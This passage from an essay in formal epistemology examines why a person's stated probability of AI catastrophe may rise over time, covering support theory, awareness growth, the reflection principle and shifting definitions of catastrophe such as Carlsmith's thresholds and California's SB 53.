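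They can also list the ways for things to go well in as much detail as the ways for them to go badly. Support theory predicts that this will lower C, and someone who searches only for bad scenarios will never find out by how much. Suppose the person judges the items separately, and those under C add up to 0.18 while those under "no AI catastrophe" add up to 0.94. The total is 1.12, so the separate judgments are too high. Scaling them down in proportion would put C at about 0.16. That is still above 0.10, which suggests that the original number was too low as well. (Items that overlap would also push the total above 1, so the person has to define them carefully.)

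The effect of vividness is easier to test with several people. Researchers could give half of them a dry summary of G and show the other half a short film with the same content. If only the film raises credences in C, the rise is probably inflated. Researchers could also ask again a month later, when the fright has worn off, after letting everyone reread the summary so that forgetting doesn't lower their credences too.

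The best evidence would come from checkable forecasts. Forecasters could estimate the chance of smaller events, such as an AI system causing a large power cut within a year, before and after listing ways those events could happen. If the second estimates were more accurate over many questions, that would support raising today's credence in C, while less accurate ones would support a discount. The result might not carry over to catastrophes, which are much rarer, and the causes of death show that a longer list can improve estimates for one category and worsen them for another.

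Both diagnoses may be partly right. In the example with an even chance of reaching 0.20, a person who attributes half of the rise to vividness arrives at a credence of 0.125 today. They have to raise their current credence and also plan to partly distrust the later one.

### What an outsider can foresee

Another person can often predict the rise without inconsistency, because reflection only connects a person's credence to what that same person expects their later credence to be. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.10 in C, and a colleague who has read a paper about G plans to send it to them on Monday. The colleague may be confident that the paper will raise the recipient's credence to 0.20. The recipient can't expect this, since they don't know about the paper. The colleague's own credence in C could be 0.20 or 0.05, and it need not change on Monday.

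The researchers with the urns were in the colleague's position. Before they added the new balls, 60% of the balls were worth more than 100 tokens. They knew that adding balls worth 375 tokens would raise this share to 68%, and that adding balls worth 15 tokens would lower it to 48%. The participants could not have known either figure.

An outsider may also know more about how the person thinks. They may notice that the person arrived at 0.10 by adding up a short list, or becomes alarmed by whatever they read last. An outsider can even predict that someone's awareness will grow when that person doesn't suspect their list is incomplete. In Schipper's model, anyone who knew how the person's views were about to split could predict the switch to 0.20.

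The situation changes if the colleague tells the person about the prediction. According to Elga, deferring completely to an advisor means believing what you expect the advisor would believe if they also had your extra evidence. But the colleague predicted the person's credence, not C, so the person needs to know the reason for the prediction. If the colleague says G is a serious problem the person has overlooked, and the person trusts this judgment, the person should raise their credence before Monday. If the colleague says the paper is frightening but weak, the person should stay at 0.10 and read it with caution. The person may also think the colleague is wrong about how they will react. But the person cannot accept the prediction, trust the credence they will have on Monday, and stay at 0.10.

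People can take an outside view of themselves by asking how others in their position have behaved. In the car experiment, non-mechanics moved only about a sixth of the missing cases to "all other problems". Someone who has set aside a credence of 0.03 for failure modes they have not thought of would need a reason to think they have done better.

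## Shifts in what counts as catastrophe

A person whose credence in "AI causes catastrophe" rises from 0.10 to 0.16 may only have begun to call more things catastrophes, without changing how likely they think any particular outcome is. The reflection principle compares credences in one proposition at two times, so it doesn't apply when the sentence expresses a different proposition at each time. The two propositions are easy to confuse because writers on AI use "catastrophe" for very different things.

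### Definitions in use

Extinction is the narrowest common definition of catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is about "the risk of extinction from AI". Other writers also count a permanent loss of human control, even if most people survive it.

Carlsmith's earlier report, the source of the 5% estimate for 2070, uses three successive thresholds. The first is that misaligned AI systems do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage by seeking power, the second is that they permanently disempower more or less everyone, and the third is that this is an existential catastrophe, which means roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates gives about 13.5% for the damage, 5.4% for the disempowerment and 5.1% for the existential catastrophe. So Carlsmith could report 5% or 13.5% from the same estimates, depending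 on which of these outcomes he calls a catastrophe.

California's threshold is far lower. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, as the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. That dollar figure is a thousandth of Carlsmith's. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the harm must arise from a single incident. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that an earlier draft set the number of victims at more than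 100.

These definitions also differ on what role AI must play. If someone uses a model's advice to make a pathogen and murders people with it, the model has materially contributed to the deaths, but many people would say the murderer caused them.

Differences in what counts as catastrophe matter more when slow scenarios are included. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that step-by-step progress in AI could end in existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems that run society, even without an openly hostile AI system or a sudden advance. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), such scenarios have only recently joined the conventional ones, in which AI systems rapidly seize control. Someone who gave "AI causes catastrophe" a probability of 0.10 some years ago may have had only a rapid takeover in mind.

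It is hard to say whether it would be a catastrophe if people lived long, comfortable lives but permanently lost all influence over important decisions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. On that description, the gradual part leads to the catastrophe but is not itself one. The people in the scenario it models are not comfortable, however, because they also lose their jobs and can no longer afford to survive.

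Let K be "AI kills a large part of humanity". Let L be "AI permanently ends human influence without killing a large part of humanity". The definitions treat the comfortable version of L as follows:

| Definition | What has to happen | Does comfortable L count? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone dies | No |
| Permanent loss of human control | People lose control and cannot regain it | Yes |
| Carlsmith's damage threshold | AI systems do over $1 trillion of damage by seeking power | Only if the systems sought power and did that much damage |
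| SB 53 | One incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage | No, if no single incident does the harm |

### Widening the word

Suppose that in January a person uses "AI causes catastrophe" to mean K and gives it a credence of 0.10. They have also thought about L and give it 0.06, but they call it "decline". Later that year they adopt their employer's new glossary, in which "catastrophe" includes L.

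| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| L | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| K or L | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| **Figure reported for "AI causes catastrophe"** | **0.10** | **0.16** |

No credence has changed. The person could have known about the glossary in January and been certain that their reported figure would rise, and still had no reason to raise their credence in K.

The betting argument doesn't work here either, because the person doesn't face a sure loss. Suppose they sell a ticket on "catastrophe" for 0.10 in January and buy one for 0.16 in December. The January ticket pays 1 if K happens, and the December ticket pays 1 if K or L happens. The person gains 0.94 if L happens and loses 0.06 otherwise, which is a fair bet on L for someone whose credence in L is 0.06.

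Lowering SB 53's casualty threshold during drafting had the same effect. The draft that the California State Assembly analysed covered AI incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, while the final law covers those that kill or seriously injure more than 50. Someone might have had a credence of 0.30 that an incident would exceed the draft's threshold, and 0.05 that the worst incident would kill or seriously injure between 51 and 100 people. Leaving aside property damage and the bill's other changes, their credence in the harm described would have been 0.30 under the draft and 0.35 under the final law.

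A ticket that pays out on whatever people call a catastrophe when the ticket is settled is different, because it is partly a bet on future usage. If the person thinks in January that there is an even chance of the word widening to include L, the ticket is worth 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.13. The reflection principle applies to this proposition as it does to any other.

### Discovering what the concept covered

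People don't always decide what their words cover. Suppose an insurer sells a policy against "serious injury", and a court later rules that lasting psychological harm is a serious injury. Under that ruling, the policy covered such harm from the day it began, so if the insurer thought the ruling was possible, it should have allowed for it in the price.

Someone may similarly use "catastrophe" for anything that would ruin humanity's prospects, without having worked out whether L would. They then read about gradual disempowerment and conclude that L was a catastrophe in their sense all along. If they think in January that there is an even chance that L belongs, and that this has no bearing on whether L will happen, their credence in C should be:

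0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.13

Once they have settled whether L belongs, their credence will be 0.16 or 0.10. Since they think it as likely as not that L belongs, reflection requires their credence in January to be the average, 0.13. A person who reports 0.10 in January has left L out altogether.

Carlsmith's report makes this kind of allowance in its last step, which gives a 95% probability that permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepted the report's figures and became certain that it would be one should raise their probability of existential catastrophe from about 5.1% to 5.4%. If they became certain that it would not, they should drop to 0, because every route to catastrophe the report considers goes through disempowerment. This is another case where a rise is likely but the expected change is zero.

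A person can assign a probability to whether L is a catastrophe in their own sense of the word, because real people have to work out what their concepts cover. If L is a catastrophe in that sense, this is arguably true whatever happens in the world, and an ideal reasoner would already know it. In Steele and Stefánsson's model, however, the possibilities are those the person regards as consistent, so "L happens and is a catastrophe" and "L happens and is not a catastrophe" can both be open until the person has thought the matter through.

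But that model cannot distinguish a discovery from a change of meaning. Steele and Stefánsson leave the basic propositions uninterpreted because they want to represent a person's credences, not what the propositions mean. Treating a proposition as the same throughout is reasonable for their nineteenth-century physicists, who did not redefine "speed" when they heard of relativity, but a proposition about "catastrophe" may not have stayed the same.

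An old bet can help test whether the meaning has shifted. Suppose L happened, and someone had bet on "AI catastrophe" in January. If the person who took the bet would feel obliged to pay, L was probably already part of C. If they would object that nobody had been talking about that sort of thing, they have since widened the word. The purpose of the original figure is also evidence. Someone who wanted to know how many hospital beds a country might need was asking about K, while someone who wanted to know whether people would keep control of their future was probably asking about L as well.

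### Coming to care about more

Suppose instead that the person understands L well and does not mind it much, because everyone would be healthy and comfortable. Ten years later they care deeply about self-government and regard L as catastrophic. Their credences in K and L are still 0.10 and 0.06, but when asked how likely catastrophe is, they now say 0.16.

Whether today's self should defer to the later one depends on what values are. If there are facts about what is good for people, and experience helps people see them, the later self may have discovered something. The January credence should then allow for L, as in the calculation that gave 0.13. If values are more like tastes, the later self is no better informed. For example, a thirty-year-old who expects to prefer quieter music at sixty has no reason to turn the volume down now. Steele and Stefánsson's principle would not apply to such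 a change either, just as it does not apply to the visitor to the arts festival.

The most defensible answer is to defer only so far as the change would come from understanding L better. Suppose the person sees a 50% chance of coming to regard L as catastrophic, and a 60% chance that such a change would reflect real insight. If they don't change, they think that their present view is right. Today's credence in C should then be:

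0.10 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.118

Their expected later figure is higher, at 0.13, but this doesn't violate the reflection principle, because the extra 0.012 comes from a change that they don't consider a guide to anything. They do need a reason for the 60%, and it helps to consider what would cause the change. A detailed account of life under L might reveal humiliations they had overlooked, and they can recognise today that this would be a good reason. Moving to a town where everyone happens to talk about self-government would be a much weaker reason.

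Values could also shift the other way, and might easily do so in L. Kulveit and colleagues worry that human values may stop guiding the systems that run society. People who have lived without influence for a generation may stop missing it. Someone who counts L as catastrophic today, and foresees this change, can expect their probability of catastrophe to fall from 0.16 to 0.10 if they live through L. They shouldn't lower it now, because their later calm would result from the very thing they fear, much as a sedative would make them calm about an operation without making it safer.

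Keeping probability and badness separate is often better for making decisions. Suppose the person rates the badness of K at 100 and that of L at 20. The expected badness is 0.10 × 100 + 0.06 × 20 = 11.2. If they later rate L at 60, it rises to 13.6, and they have more reason to spend money on prevention. Their credences have not changed, and they have not had to decide whether to call L a "catastrophe".

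### Roussos's two stages

In the case discussed so far, the person had already thought of L in January. If L is new to them, they first have to work out which of the propositions they can now distinguish corresponds to the old C. This is awareness revision, the first of Roussos's two stages. The old credences constrain the new ones only in the second stage, belief extension.

The first stage pairs each old proposition with exactly one new proposition. The pairing has to preserve "and" and "or", so if it pairs A with C and B with D, it has to pair "A or B" with "C or D". It need not preserve "not", because "not a thriller" covers more once the filmgoer has thought of dramas.

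Suppose the person began with just two possibilities, "AI causes catastrophe" at 0.10 and "all is well" at 0.90. They can now distinguish K, L and "neither", and they give L a credence of 0.06. There are three natural pairings. In each, reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratio between the partners of the two old propositions at 1:9:

| Partner of "catastrophe" | Partner of "all is well" | K | L | Neither | K or L |
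|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | Neither | 0.094 | 0.06 | 0.846 | **0.154** |
| K or L | Neither | 0.040 | 0.06 | 0.900 | **0.100** |
| K | L or neither | 0.100 | 0.06 | 0.840 | **0.160** |

The top two rows correspond to the narrow and the wide C. In the bottom row, the person had been counting L as a way for all to be well. The same rule for credences gives three different answers only because the pairing differs.

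Roussos proposes choosing the pairing that best preserves the reasoning behind the person's earlier view, where the new idea has not disturbed that reasoning. This explains why "tails" should keep its probability in Mahtani's coin example, since the 0.5 came from the coin having two sides, not from the picture on one of them. The partner of "catastrophe" is K if the person reached 0.10 by estimating death tolls, and "K or L" if they reached it by asking how likely people are to lose control of AI for good.

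Roussos calls this a partial proposal, and it has an obvious difficulty with C. Many people reach a figure by combining a few scenarios, a general sense of how new technologies turn out, and other people's numbers. This reasoning may fit two of the pairings equally well.

The reflection principle also depends on this first stage. To compare today's credence in C with next year's, a person has to know which of next year's propositions is C. They can't do this pairing in advance for ideas they haven't had, but they can write down today why they said 0.10, because they will need that record to do the pairing later.

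### The description one has in mind

A person can also think of one thing under two descriptions without realising that both describe the same thing. A reader who doesn't know that George Orwell was Eric Blair may trust Orwell's judgment of a novel but not Blair's. In *Objects of Credence* (2024), Anna Mahtani argues that such differences matter to theories of rational belief and choice. Someone might give 0.10 to "AI causes catastrophe" and 0.16 to "K or L", and only later realise that the two are equivalent as they use the word "catastrophe". If credences depend on the description, a principle that compares credences at two times must also keep the description fixed.

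Mahtani applies the idea to the people one defers to, using a card game called The Mug. Three players, Alice, Bob and Carol, each receive one card face down. One of them, the mug, is certain to get a joker, and another, the lucky player, an ace. A fair coin decides which of the two cards the third player gets. Nobody knows who has which role. Before looking, each player has a credence of 1/2 that the dealer dealt two aces. A player who then sees a joker lowers that credence to 1/3, and one who sees an ace raises it to 2/3.

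Alice has not looked yet. She knows that the mug, who has looked, has more evidence than she does and a credence of 1/3, and that the lucky player also has more evidence than she does but a credence of 2/3. She can't defer to both. Mahtani's solution is that one should defer to someone under a description only if that person knows the description fits them, or would keep the same credence on finding out. The mug does not know that they are the mug, and would return to 1/2 on finding out, because the mug was always going to get a joker.

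A person can make the same mistake with their own later selves. Suppose their credence in C is 0.10 now and will be either 0.16 or 0.04 in June, with equal chances. The more worried of their present and June selves has a credence of 0.16 if it rises and 0.10 if it falls, which averages 0.13. The person should still stay at 0.10, because if their credence is going to fall, the more worried self is the present one, who doesn't know about the fall and would move to 0.04 on learning of it.

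Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, replies that a simpler repair is enough. Someone who trusts several people under such descriptions should adopt the mean of their credences, which for Alice is the mean of 1/3 and 2/3, or 1/2. The same rule works for the person's own selves, because the less worried of the two has an average credence of 0.07, and the mean of 0.13 and 0.07 is 0.10.

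But a plain mean relies on the symmetry of these cases. Suppose there are four players: two mugs, one lucky player and one whose card depends on the coin. Before looking, each player still has a credence of 1/2 that there are two aces. A player who sees a joker lowers this to 0.40, and one who sees an ace raises it to about 0.67. The mean for the two mugs and the lucky player is about 0.49, so Alice would have to change her credence for no reason. Mahtani's condition avoids this but makes the principle more complicated.

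Both repairs concern whom to trust. To decide whether "catastrophe" and "K or L" describe the same proposition, a person still needs something like Roussos's pairing or the test of the old bet.

### Categories that widen unnoticed

The person with the glossary knew that they were changing their usage, but experiments suggest that people can also widen a category without meaning to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers warned them about the change or offered them money for being consistent. When blue dots became more common, the category narrowed.

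The effect also appeared in more complex judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, participants saw threats in faces they had previously judged harmless. As unethical research proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Later studies have reproduced the effect and found limits to it. Devine and colleagues (2022), in *Human ageing is associated with more rigid concept spaces*, found it in judgments of colour and ethics, but more weakly in older adults than in younger ones. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found it when participants received no feedback. Participants who were told after each answer whether they were right instead became more reluctant to apply the label to doubtful cases as clear ones grew rare.

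Nobody gives feedback on whether a scenario would be a catastrophe, so judgments about C are more like those of the participants who received no feedback. Someone who reviews reports of AI accidents for a living may start to describe middling accidents as catastrophic if severe ones become rarer. Their credence in K might fall from 0.10 to 0.08 because AI has become safer. If they have also begun to include L in C, and their credence in L is 0.06, they will report 0.14 for C and believe that they have become more worried.

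The comparison is limited because participants judged hundreds of examples in a row, while most people consider only a handful of AI catastrophes, all of them imaginary. The experiments also imply that a person who reads many stories about extinction may start using "catastrophe" more narrowly. The probability they report could then fall as they learn of more failure modes, and this fall would be no better evidence about AI than the rise in the reviewer's figure.

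### Fixing the definition in advance

To prevent such drift, a person could write down a definition in January and keep to it. For example, C might be "before 2100, AI systems cause the deaths of more than a tenth of all people within five years". This restores much of the argument against expecting a rise, because the definition already covers unforeseen ways of killing that many people.

This definition excludes L, however bad it would be, and any comparable harm that nobody has described yet. A person who later finds the definition too narrow will want to ask a new question, and their January figure is not an answer to it. Adding a broader phrase such as "or anything equally bad" would include L, but the person would then have to allow in January for whatever else might qualify, and changes in their values would matter again.

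Even a careful definition leaves some words vague. SB 53 specifies an exact number of victims, but people can disagree about what makes an injury serious, a contribution material or a series of failures a single incident. "Permanent" loss of control is even harder to judge, because at any given date people might still recover control later. In the definition that refers to a tenth of all people, "cause" is the difficult word. A person might have a credence of 0.08 that AI systems will cause such a catastrophe without anyone intending it, and 0.12 if they also count attacks in which people used AI.

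Each reading gives a separate proposition, and reflection applies to each, so the person must not expect either the 0.08 or the 0.12 to rise on average. But the probability they report can rise from 0.08 to 0.12 if they shift from one reading to the other. Like the rise from the glossary, this one doesn't violate reflection, because the two numbers are probabilities of different propositions.

One could then say that a person expects C to rise only if they expect it to rise on every reading. Mahtani proposes a similar rule in welfare economics, where one policy counts as better for everyone only if it is better under every way of naming the people affected. Bovens objects that the rule is too strict. Suppose a dose of medicine works well for one patient but hardly at all if two share it. Alice and Belinda would both rather toss a coin for it than share it. But if we call the winner "Ms Lucky"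 and the loser "Ms Unlucky", Ms Unlucky is certain to get nothing, so the coin toss is no longer better under every set of names. Contrived readings of "catastrophe" would cause the same problem, so only readings that the person could sincerely have meant in January should count.

The person can report two figures, one for catastrophe as originally defined, with the original reading of "cause", and one for any harms added since. They update the first every January. If they still expect it to rise, the reason can't be a change in what "catastrophe" means.
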